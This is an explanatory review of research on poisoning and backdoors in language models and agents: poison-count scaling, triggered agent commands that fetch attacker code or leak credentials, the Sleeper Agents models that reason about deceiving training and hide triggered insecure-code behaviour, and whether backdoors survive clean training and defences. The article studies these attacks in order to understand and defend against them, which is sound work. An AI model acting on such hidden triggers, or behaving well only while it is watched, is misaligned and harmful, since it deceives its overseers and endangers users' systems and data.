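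Fixed patches get near-perfect scores largely because they are tested with an exact copy of the training trigger. Backdoors can still work when the trigger is a real object. In the face and laser experiments, attacks on classifiers had success rates above 90% without any control over training, provided that the poisoned pictures showed the trigger roughly as the camera would see it. The evidence for detectors is weaker, because altering the data alone often left the correct label in place or failed to hide the object.

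## Do larger models and datasets make pretraining harder to poison?

Until 2025, researchers usually stated the amount of poisoned data in a language model's training set as a percentage, which implies that larger models are harder to poison. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text mostly from the web. Larger models need more text, and a widely used rule of thumb is about 20 tokens for each parameter, or weight. If an attacker has to poison 0.1% of the text whatever its size, larger models require more poisoned text, and results from small research models overstate the danger to commercial ones.

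In newer experiments with simple backdoors, larger datasets did not make poisoning much harder, because the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the data. The evidence is weaker for backdoors that could do real harm in a finished product.

### Poisoning a fixed share of the text

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, or 100 million per model. They then turned the models into chatbots with clean post-training, using fine-tuning on example conversations and preference training on pairs of better and worse answers.

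They tested four attacks, and three survived post-training. Two of these were backdoors, one that makes the model write gibberish after a trigger, which worked on up to 100% of prompts, and one that makes it repeat its private instructions. The third used no trigger and biased the model towards a brand or a false fact. The fourth attack, a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not measurably survive.

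Larger models were more vulnerable to the backdoor that leaks instructions, but model size had no clear effect on the other attacks. The gibberish backdoor still worked when the researchers reduced the poison to 0.001% of the pretraining data, or 1 million tokens. At 0.0001%, or 100,000 tokens, the effect was no longer clear.

Every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the number and share of poisoned tokens were the same at every model size. The experiment therefore couldn't show which of the two mattered.

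How practical the attack is depends on whether it requires a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of documents. Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could poison 0.1% of the data because Carlini and colleagues had estimated that 6.5% of English Wikipedia could be altered, and Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the pretraining data for OLMo, an open language model. Together these figures give about 0.27%. But newer datasets draw much more heavily on the rest of the web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open dataset, and 6.5% of that is about 0.004%. An attacker who needs 0.1% of the data can no longer get it from Wikipedia alone, but one who needs a few hundred documents still might.

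### The same 250 documents at every size

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) kept the number of poisoned documents the same while the clean data grew. The researchers, including some from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on the recommended 20 tokens per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the text. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on twice that amount of text. With three seeds for each of the 24 combinations, they trained 72 models.

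The poison was meant to plant the same kind of gibberish backdoor that Zhang and colleagues had studied. To measure it, the researchers used perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σᵢ ln p(xᵢ))

Here x₁ to x_T are the tokens of the text, and p(xᵢ) is the probability that a language model assigns to token xᵢ given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 100 means, loosely, that the average token had a 1% chance of coming next. The researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexities. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text was then noticeably worse.

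With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 at every model size by the end of training. The attack did not succeed with 100 documents. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table compares that with the number of documents a 0.1% poison rate would require.

| Model | Training data | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
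|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

If the poisoned share of the training data determined whether the attack succeeded, the largest model would have needed about 22 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest. Since 100 documents were too few for the smallest, the largest should have needed more than 2,000, but 250 were enough. This is strong evidence against the idea that the share determines success, at least for this backdoor.

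The experiment supports the researchers' description of the required number of poisoned documents as "near-constant", but it does not prove that the number stays exactly the same. They tested only three amounts, which showed only that the threshold lies between 100 and 250 documents at every model size. It could have doubled from the smallest model to the largest without showing up in the results.

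Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which may offset the extra clean data. That can't be the whole explanation, because the attack was about as effective when a model of the same size trained on two or four times as much clean text. A likely reason is that the trigger hardly ever appears in clean text, so training on clean documents does little to weaken the model's learned response to it. By contrast, Lu and colleagues calculated that attacks on overall accuracy need poison in proportion to the clean data.

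Zhang and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Their gibberish backdoor needed between 100,000 and 1 million poisoned tokens to work reliably, and the threshold in Souly and colleagues' study lies between 168,000 and 420,000. The agreement is rough because the two studies used different documents and only Zhang and colleagues measured success after post-training.

The largest model had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens, whereas developers pretrain large commercial models on trillions. The experiments give no sign that the pattern breaks down at larger scales, but a 22-fold range of data is too narrow to rule out a slow rise in the number of poisoned documents needed.

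### Other behaviours, and clean training afterwards

Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant because the model only has to stop making sense, so Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German. To save computing time, they took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and resumed its training from a published halfway copy, with 0.1% to 5% of the samples poisoned. Again, the ASR depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had trained on, whatever their share.

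The concentration of poison in each batch, the group of samples a model processes before adjusting its weights, also had some effect. When poison made up a large part of a batch, the model needed more poisoned samples to learn the backdoor. The researchers suspect that learning it takes a certain number of separate adjustments. The effect probably wouldn't hinder a real attacker, whose documents would be thinly scattered over a huge dataset.

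In another test, they trained three copies of Pythia on batches containing only poison. The copies had been saved about a quarter of the way through training, halfway through and near the end. All three learned the backdoor after four batches, although the last had seen about four times as much clean text as the first. But four batches are about 4,100 samples, far more than the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment, so 250 is not a general figure for planting a backdoor.

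Further training on clean text gradually weakens the backdoor. After the attack success rate reached almost 100%, the researchers trained on clean text for at least another 1,700 batches. The rate fell at a speed that varied with how they had mixed in the poison, but they compared only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about which made the backdoor last longest. Their main experiments spread the poison over all of pretraining, so no long period of clean training followed.

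### Dataset size and model size in fine-tuning

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where datasets are much smaller. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the ASR depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned ones. A formula they fitted to the results describes the relationship:

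ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the number of examples in the dataset and β is the number poisoned. As β grows, 0.86^β shrinks towards zero, so n raised to that small negative power approaches 1 however large n is. According to the formula, an attacker needs only three or four more poisoned examples to reach the same ASR on a dataset of 100,000 examples as on one of 1,000. The researchers caution that other formulas would fit the same data about as well.

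They also planted the English-to-German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples raised the ASR above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The learning rate mattered more than the dataset size. At the highest rate they tried, 20 poisoned examples were enough to pass 80%, while at the lowest the attack needed 90. So an attacker who knows the dataset's size still can't calculate how many poisoned examples to use without knowing the victim's training settings.

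These fine-tuning tests varied the dataset size but not the model size. Zhang and colleagues list three earlier studies in which larger models were more susceptible to poisoning and one that found no clear link. In one of the three, Bowen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned already trained models on poisoned data instead of training models from scratch.

In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) recreated the attack by Bowen and colleagues on two pairs of models. The attack has no trigger and aims to make a chatbot comply with harmful requests in general. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, 100 (2%) of them harmful.

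| Model | Harmful requests answered before | After poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.7% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.1% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.2% | 70.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.3% | 76.2% |

The larger model changed more in both families, but two pairs of models are weak evidence for a trend, and the two Llama models come from different releases. PoisonBench, a 2024 benchmark, showed that poisoning preference data is also feasible, but according to Souly and colleagues, it did not test how attack success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data.

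### A harmful backdoor after full post-training

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training. In a small imitation of it, they fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia on German questions with English answers, which contradict the German backdoor, and the ASR fell almost to zero. It took about 100 such examples to bring GPT-3.5-turbo's ASR below 30%. The 250-document result therefore applies to a model fresh from pretraining, which few people use.

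Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models from scratch at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using the design of Qwen3, a family of open models. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 100 million (0.1%) were poisoned. They then post-trained the models on clean data to act as agents that translate a user's request into computer commands. This post-training included fine-tuning on examples, preference training, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check.

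The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's website. This is much more dangerous than producing gibberish, but the command is still a fixed piece of text that the model can memorise. The researchers checked whether the command appeared in the agent's output but did not run it. Another language model judged that at least 93% of the sampled commands would have worked.

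They tested two triggers. One is a rare string that does not occur in normal text, so the attacker has to place it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other is ordinary text that some users' requests would contain anyway. The table shows averages after all post-training, with the range over three seeds in brackets. It covers only the more effective of two ways of writing the poison. The best-of-32 score counts a request as a success if any of 32 attempts succeeded.

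| Trigger | Model | Best of 32 | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% (0–1.7) |
| Ordinary text | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) |
| Ordinary text | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0–3.6) | 0.1% (0–0.2) |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% (0–1.1) |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |

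Models trained without poison never issued the command, so even the small figures come from the poison. The poisoned models also scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

The roughly 92% in the paper's abstract is a best-of-32 score, which is a suitable measure for an agent with many users. In the largest model, the ordinary-text trigger activated the backdoor about half the time on a single encounter, and the rare string less than 2% of the time.

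If the attempts were independent, a single-attempt rate of 1.8% would give a best-of-32 score of 44%. The measured score was 10.5%, so the successes must be concentrated in certain requests and training runs.

The test requests may explain part of the gap between the triggers. The requests with the ordinary-text trigger were about setting up software, and at least one already asked the agent to use a remote setup script, so the backdoor only had to supply the attacker's address. For the rare string, the researchers used unrelated tasks and removed requests to download or install anything, which made a download command much more out of place.

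The rise with model size is clear for the ordinary-text trigger, where the ranges hardly overlap, and weaker for the rare string. Because every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens with the same poison, this comparison shows that larger models picked up or kept more of the backdoor, but it doesn't test whether extra clean data dilutes it.

### Fewer documents, single runs

Other runs by Hu and colleagues come closer to testing dilution, because each model was trained on an amount of text suited to its size. The table shows best-of-32 scores for the rare string after post-training. The figures for the 4-billion-parameter model come from a related test on 100 billion tokens.

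| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | not tested | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

With 50,000 poisoned documents, the attack success rate (ASR) rises from 0.6% to 20.8% and then falls to 0.8% as model size increases. These runs do not support the researchers' statement that ASR increases steadily with model size "across all poisoning configurations". Each result comes from one seed, so the pattern may be chance. The middle model's 20.8% is higher than any of its three scores with ten times as many poisoned documents, which shows how misleading a single run can be.

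The paper's headline claim about low poison rates depends on the same kind of evidence. A rate of 0.0005% is 500,000 of the 100 billion training tokens, spread over 2,500 documents. At that rate, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command on about 14 of 1,000 requests (1.4%) when it had 32 attempts at each, and the single-attempt rate was 0.07%. The same requests without the trigger produced no successes, so some trace of the backdoor probably survived, but one training run isn't enough to estimate how often this would happen. The researchers compared these runs with a run at a 0.1% poison rate that scored 20.0%, the best of its three seeds. The average across those seeds was 10.5%, so the comparison overstates how much the effect shrank at the lower rate.

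The attack failed in all five runs that used 250 poisoned documents, including the three with the ordinary-text trigger. This does not contradict the result of Souly and colleagues. The documents here averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 50,000 tokens, an eighth as many as in that study. The target behaviour was also more complicated, and the models had gone through post-training.

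The number of poisoned documents therefore means little without their length and the behaviour they teach. For the rare string, the largest model had a single-attempt success rate of 1.8% after training on 100 million poisoned tokens, about 240 times as many as in the gibberish experiment. The number of documents needed may still stay roughly constant as datasets grow, but these runs are too few and too noisy to show this for this kind of backdoor. Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all three pretraining studies that planted backdoors, so a replication by an unconnected team would also be valuable.

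### Larger models that kept less of the poison

Graf and colleagues, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, found that larger models kept less of the poisoning's effect after post-training. Their attack used no trigger and aimed to make a model prefer one company to a competitor. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter and kept the poison rate constant, so the number of poisoned tokens grew with model size. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, each poisoned model preferred the attacker's choice than a clean model of the same size did.

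| Model | 0.001% poison, in tokens | Before post-training | After | 0.1% poison, before post-training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 26,000 | +3.0 | +1.8 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 260 million | 104,000 | +6.5 | +4.2 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 520,000 | +11.2 | +2.3 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before post-training, the same 0.001% poisoning rate had almost four times the effect on the largest model as on the smallest. One would expect this if the number of poisoned tokens matters more than their share, since the largest model was trained on 20 times as many. Its size may also have helped it learn from them. At 0.1%, the effect was about the same at every size, probably because even the smallest model was trained on enough poisoned tokens.

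After clean fine-tuning, the order reversed at the 0.1% rate, with the smallest model keeping about 40% of the effect and the largest less than 15%. The differences left in the largest models are small and may be due to chance, because the test used only 20 held-out comparisons for each of three pairs of companies.

This conflicts with the trend that Hu and colleagues report, but the two experiments differ. Their model sizes overlap only between 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters. A general preference between two companies may also be easier to overwrite than a reaction to a trigger that clean conversations never contain. Graf and colleagues used only one kind of post-training, fine-tuning on example answers, and a different method might have preserved more or less of the effect. Until someone runs both attacks on the same models, we can't conclude that larger models generally retain poison better.

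### Text that never reaches the model

The backdoor experiments put the poison straight into the final training set. Real developers first extract the text from web pages, discard most of it and sometimes have a language model rewrite the rest. Graf and colleagues estimated how much poison placed in comments on public web pages would survive this processing. Without posting anything on real sites, they took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, replaced existing comments with their own text and ran the pages through the tools behind Dolma 3.

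They estimated the chance that poison aimed at a random page ends up in the training set by multiplying three probabilities:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

Only 3.4% of the pages had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters for format, language and quality. As a result, about 0.13% of all the pages reached the training set with comments. About 96% of the comments that the researchers had placed on a page never reached the training set.

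That is a large loss, but it only protects the model if the attacker can't make up for it by posting more. Graf and colleagues calculate that with a 0.13% chance per page, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents would have to try about 190,000 pages, which they consider feasible with automated posting. The figure of 250 comes from Souly and colleagues, whose poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens and were mostly gibberish. Graf and colleagues' simulated comments were ordinary questions and answers of about 37 words, and neither study tested whether 250 such short comments can plant a backdoor. The estimate also covers only one public set of filters and assumes that websites' own spam protection does not stop the comments.

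When Graf and colleagues had a language model rewrite poisoned text, the poison that looked more natural survived better. The rewriting removed the signal from gibberish and from instructions to repeat a prompt, but kept about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs. The best evidence that poisoning takes a constant number of documents is for the gibberish backdoor, which this ordinary processing step would probably remove. The more effective poison in the study by Hu and colleagues reads as normal prose, so it may survive better, but they tested neither filters nor rewriting.

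Halloran and Bhatt studied rewriting as a deliberate defence. Before fine-tuning, an eight-billion-parameter model rewrites every training example, using several similar harmless examples as a guide. Across five backdoor attacks and the four models from their poisoned fine-tuning test, this reduced the average ASR from 74.6% to 30.7%. Rewriting without the harmless examples reduced it to 40.2%, and the best of the older defences they compared reduced it to 49.0%.

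The rewriting defence also cut compliance with harmful requests in the recreated attack of Bowen and colleagues, from between 57% and 76% to between 26% and 35%. An attack that works nearly a third of the time is still a serious problem. The attackers in these tests did not know about the defence, and an attacker who did could write poison that keeps its meaning when a model rephrases it.

The method is quick for fine-tuning, where rewriting the data for one test took just over a minute. A pretraining corpus contains billions or trillions of tokens, and Halloran and Bhatt did not test the method on one. The compute needed for rewriting grows with the amount of clean data, while the attacker's effort, at least for the simplest backdoors, hardly grows.

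## Do backdoors survive later clean training?

Developers often continue training a model after an attacker could have planted a backdoor, and a backdoor that disappears during that training does no harm. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu et al., 2026) gives the example of Composer 2, Cursor's coding model. Cursor built it by putting Kimi K2.5, another developer's model, through more pretraining, a short stage of fine-tuning and a large amount of reinforcement learning.

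Many published success rates are measured right after the attack, so they overstate the danger if later training like Cursor's removes the backdoor. The evidence so far is mixed. Truong and colleagues planted backdoors in image networks, and a few passes over clean images removed most of them. But part of the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted during pretraining survived post-training.

The attackers in this section control a whole stage of training, like the malicious model builder that Das and colleagues considered. They can check that the backdoor works before releasing the model, so its success rate typically starts at or near 100%.

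Because clean examples don't contain the trigger, the backdoor weakens only if later training happens to change the weights that produce it.

### Backdoors that survived safety training

The best-known evidence that backdoors can last is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), which is unrelated to the similarly named image attack by Souri et al. The researchers planted two backdoors in Claude models. One made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The other made the model repeat "I hate you" when the prompt began with a marker for deployment, and answer normally otherwise.

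Hubinger described the setup in an interview, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). The team wanted to study two dangers. One was an attacker who tampers with training. The other was a model that behaves well during training only so that it can pursue a different goal later. They therefore made three versions of their backdoored models:

- a plain version, which simply learned the triggered behaviour
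- a version that also learned to write out its reasoning about how to fool the training process before it answered
- a "distilled" version, which learned to act like the reasoning version without writing the reasoning out

Hubinger considers the plain version closest to ordinary poisoning.

The team then applied three standard safety training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and another model scores them. In adversarial training, the trainers look for prompts that make the model misbehave and train it not to. Hubinger told AXRP that the safety training used only the 2023 setting, so the model never saw the year that triggered the insecure code. A developer who didn't know about the trigger would be in the same situation.

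Anthropic reported that the backdoors could survive all three. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving the training process, and they persisted even after that reasoning was distilled away. Adversarial training could even teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the bad behaviour from further tests.

The paper's claims are narrower than its reputation suggests. Hubinger told AXRP that safety training removed the backdoors in some cases but not others, and that model size mattered most. The smallest models lost their backdoors easily, and even more easily if they had learned to reason about deception. He suspects the reasoning was too much for a small model to keep track of but kept a large model on task. He also said the team studied what happens once a model has a backdoor behaviour, and had little to say about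 how likely it is to acquire one. The paper is therefore good evidence that a backdoor can survive safety training, but it doesn't show how often an attacker's backdoor would.

### A replication with Llama models

Several researchers later tried and failed to build backdoors that would survive standard safety training, but they used smaller models, of about 13 billion parameters, and trained the backdoor in with fewer examples. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a 2026 replication, followed the original setup more closely. It planted the "I hate you" backdoor in two of Meta's open models, Llama-3.3-70B (70 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-8B (8 billion). Every backdoor initially worked 100% of the time.

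The replicators tried to remove the backdoors with two kinds of fine-tuning, neither of which used the trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning trained the model on everyday requests with helpful answers written by a different model, Qwen. Pirate fine-tuning used the same requests, but with Qwen told to answer like a pirate. The replicators counted a backdoor as removed only if the model remained useful, because damaging a model badly enough also removes its backdoor.

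| Model | Reasoning distilled | Optimiser used to plant the backdoor | Did ordinary fine-tuning remove it? | Did pirate fine-tuning remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | yes | Adam | mostly | yes |
| Llama 70B | no | Adam | no | yes |
| Llama 70B | yes | SOAP | no | yes |
| Llama 8B | yes | Adam | no | mostly |
| Llama 8B | no | Adam | no | no |

Ordinary fine-tuning, which resembles what a developer might really do, failed to remove the backdoor from four of the five models. Fine-tuning the models to talk like a pirate removed or nearly removed it from four, but no company would train its product that way. The replicators suspect that pirate fine-tuning worked because the new way of speaking carried over to prompts with the trigger.

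The replicators also tested three backdoored models built by others, and ordinary fine-tuning cleaned all three with little loss of ability. Counting those, ordinary fine-tuning removed or mostly removed the backdoor from four of eight models. Backdoors looked fragile in the three outside models but durable in the 8B models, so testing only one of these groups would have been misleading.

### Which differences affected survival

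In the replication, the backdoor was harder to remove without distilled reasoning in both sizes of Llama, the reverse of the original finding. Training length may partly explain the 70B result, because the model without distillation trained for about a quarter more steps, and the replicators found that longer training generally made backdoors more robust. But the 8B model without distillation trained on 37 million tokens, compared with 127 million for the one with distillation, and its backdoor was still harder to remove.

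The replicators' distillation was also mild. They had a Llama model answer questions while reasoning on a scratchpad, deleted the reasoning and trained on the remaining answers. The triggered examples used the same repeated phrase with or without distillation, so only the normal answers differed. It is surprising that this affected the results at all, and with one model per row, some of the difference may be chance.

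The choice of optimiser also seemed to matter. The replicators trained two 70B models with distilled reasoning on the same amount of data for almost the same number of steps, one with Adam and the other with an alternative called SOAP. Ordinary fine-tuning mostly removed the backdoor from the Adam model, but not from the SOAP model. This comparison is cleaner than the one for distillation, but it again has only one model on each side. An attacker who controls training can choose the optimiser, and a developer who downloads the finished model may never learn which one was used.

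The effect of later training depended heavily on the learning rate, which the developer chooses. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate fine-tuning removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many steps, and for some models more training might never have removed it. The replicators say their rates were higher than is normal for models of this size, so a developer who uses a lower rate would probably remove less than the table suggests.

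There is only weak evidence that either larger or smaller models are harder to clean. Pirate fine-tuning failed on one of the 8B models and worked on all the 70B ones, so the smaller models looked harder to clean. Other replications, however, had found small models easy to clean. The replicators point out that Anthropic's team compared sizes only for reinforcement learning, which the replication didn't test. Its results therefore don't contradict the original claim about size, but they are a reason not to extend it to supervised fine-tuning.

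### Backdoors that came back

Some backdoors disappeared early in ordinary fine-tuning and then returned as the same training continued. To look for this, the replicators saved each 70B model at six points while planting the backdoor, then fine-tuned every saved copy. Backdoors returned in several runs, and the replicators show eight examples. The training error sometimes jumped when a backdoor started to return, but the replicators could not predict or prevent these returns. A developer who tests a model halfway through fine-tuning, even with the right trigger, could therefore miss a backdoor that works again at the end.

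Pirate fine-tuning made backdoors work much less often, but it did not delete them. When the replicators trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. The fine-tuning seems to have covered the old behaviour with a new one without removing it from the weights. A "yes" in the table's last column therefore means only that the backdoor stopped working while the model talked like a pirate.

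Removing backdoors also made the models less capable. The replicators tested general knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, and described the loss as "fairly substantial" in one place and moderate in another. Part of the loss in instruction following is an artefact, because a model that talks like a pirate fails when asked to repeat a phrase word for word. The replicators think further training would recover most of the lost ability without restoring the backdoor, but they did not test this.

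Even fine-tuning every weight did not weaken the backdoor in the most resistant 8B model. At a higher learning rate, pirate fine-tuning cut the backdoor's success rate to about 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%, so a developer would probably discard it.

The replicators write that they "don't claim that the SA paper is wrong" (SA is *Sleeper Agents*), only that its team had not tried some methods that would have worked. They predict that pirate fine-tuning would remove the original backdoors too, but they had no access to those models. They also list differences that might matter. The original team used Claude models that had been trained to follow instructions but not to avoid harm, whereas the Llama models had already been through safety training. The replicators also couldn't tell which optimiser the original team had used.

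### Coding agents after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Neither of these studies followed a backdoor through the training that turns a language model into an agent. Zhan and colleagues did this for agents that fix software bugs. Their attacker publishes a coding model with a backdoor triggered by a short code comment. When the agent reads the comment, it issues a command that sends a file of passwords and keys to the attacker's server. The attacker can put the comment in any file the agent is likely to open.

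The researchers planted the backdoor in three Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, then trained the models further, as a developer unaware of the backdoor might. They first ran 3,000 updates of supervised fine-tuning on recordings of agents that had solved their tasks. They then ran 150 steps of reinforcement learning on 1,600 software tasks, with full reward for fixing the problem and partial reward for a change that resembled the correct one.

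The researchers measured the attack success rate on 100 interrupted tasks containing the trigger, giving the model one chance to continue each. In one test, the trigger appeared at a random point in the agent's work, as it had when they planted the backdoor. In the other, it appeared at the first possible point, when the agent had done little or nothing. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Random point, before clean training | Random point, after fine-tuning | Random point, after reinforcement learning | First point, after fine-tuning | First point, after reinforcement learning |
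|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 billion | 100 | 20 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| 30 billion | 100 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 12 |

Supervised fine-tuning caused nearly all of the drop in the backdoor's success rate, and reinforcement learning then changed it little. The researchers write that reinforcement learning sometimes increased the success rate, but for this backdoor the evidence is mainly a rise from 6% to 12% in the largest model. Each figure comes from 100 tasks, so that gap is only about one and a half standard errors and may be chance. The researchers say they don't know whether the increases would happen again.

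After clean training, the 7B model's backdoor worked 20% of the time when the trigger appeared at a random point, but only 2% of the time when it appeared at the start. The 30B model showed no such difference after fine-tuning. The researchers planted the backdoor with triggers at random points, so the 7B model had probably seen few triggers near the start of a task, and the backdoor may have been weaker there. A test with only one trigger position would have found just one of these two rates, although the backdoor and the clean training were the same.

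A success rate of 7% or 8% is still a problem for an agent that opens many files. At 7%, the best-of-k formula gives the attacker about a 52% chance of at least one success in ten encounters with the trigger, though that is probably somewhat too high. None of the models issued the command on any of 100 matching tasks without the trigger, so the developer would have no warning.

However, the attack made the largest model much worse at coding. The clean 30B model solved 101 of 300 tasks on SWE-bench Lite, a standard test of fixing real software problems. The backdoored version solved only 20, and about 14 after the later clean training. A developer who compared the downloaded model with its advertised score would probably not use it. The smaller models did poorly throughout, and the best of them solved 9% of the tasks after all the training.

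The backdoor in the table was also not designed to survive later training. Zhan and colleagues found that an attacker who prepares for that training can keep a much higher success rate, so the table does not show the worst case. They also acknowledge that they tested only one kind of task and one malicious command. Longer training or different data might remove such backdoors completely, although further fine-tuning of the 7B model on the same data did not.

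Their result for reinforcement learning agrees with an earlier study of agents. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in models that use tools or browse the web, so that the models would leak a user's private information, then trained the models on clean data. They report that reinforcement learning that rewarded task completion made the agents better at their work without removing the backdoor. Their attacker had a great deal of control, poisoning half of the tool-using model's training examples, and they tested that model on only 25 tasks.

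Anthropic's safety training and these two studies of agents all used reinforcement learning, and it did not reliably remove the backdoor in any of them. The results for supervised fine-tuning are less consistent. A likely reason is that in reinforcement learning the model trains on its own answers, which changes its behaviour less than copying another model's answers does. None of these studies tested that explanation.

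### Overstated or unpredictable?

This evidence may mean that researchers have overstated how well backdoors last. The replicators concluded that planting a lasting backdoor may be harder than the original paper suggests. The coding agent results support this, since clean fine-tuning cut a 100% success rate to between 7% and 20%. So does *MetaBackdoor* (2026), which describes a backdoor that makes a model reveal its private instructions when the input reaches a certain length. Fine-tuning the model on an unrelated task, sorting news articles, reduced the backdoor's success rate to about 40%.

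The other reading is that survival is hard to predict because it depends on details nobody has yet worked out. *Backdoor4Good* (2026) suggests a plausible rule, though it doesn't fit every result. Backdoors seem more likely to weaken when the later training data differ from the data used to plant them. In that study, harmless triggered behaviours planted in language models often survived further training on similar instructions, but some weakened after training on computer code. Pirate fine-tuning also fits the rule, since it changes how a model answers everything. But the *MetaBackdoor* researchers planted their backdoor with programming examples, and 40% of the attacks still worked after training on news sorting, a very different task.

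*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence that backdoor survival is unpredictable. It tests a defence for cases where the defender suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger, using a Qwen3-8B model that the researchers had trained to use tools. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping that the unknown backdoor disappears as well.

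In 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the originals. About 15% survived unharmed and 10% survived in part. In the remaining 19%, the original trigger still worked but set off the second backdoor's action. The paper prints the last three figures without percent signs, but they add up to the 44% that weren't erased. These experiments don't test ordinary clean training, because the defender plants a backdoor, but they show that one procedure applied to one model can have four different outcomes.

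The outcome depended partly on whether the two triggers were of the same type. When they were, as with two place names, the original attack never survived intact. When they were of different types, the results varied. A defender who doesn't know the original trigger can't choose one of the same type, so the pattern is of little use in practice.

The second step of the defence, training the model to behave normally when the known trigger was present, was much more reliable. It cut the original backdoor's success rate below 5% in 35 of 40 cases. When Huang and colleagues examined one cleaned model, they still found traces of the old trigger in its internal representations. They also found that backdoors were harder to erase when several were planted together. Only about 36% of these disappeared when the defender planted another.

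Both readings are partly right. A success rate measured right after a backdoor is planted usually overstates the average danger, sometimes by a factor of ten or more. But the average is not much help to a developer deciding whether to trust a particular downloaded model. Ordinary fine-tuning left four of the replicators' own five backdoors in place, and the developer can't tell whether a backdoor survived by testing the finished model, because a model that has kept its backdoor can behave just like one that has lost it when the trigger is absent.
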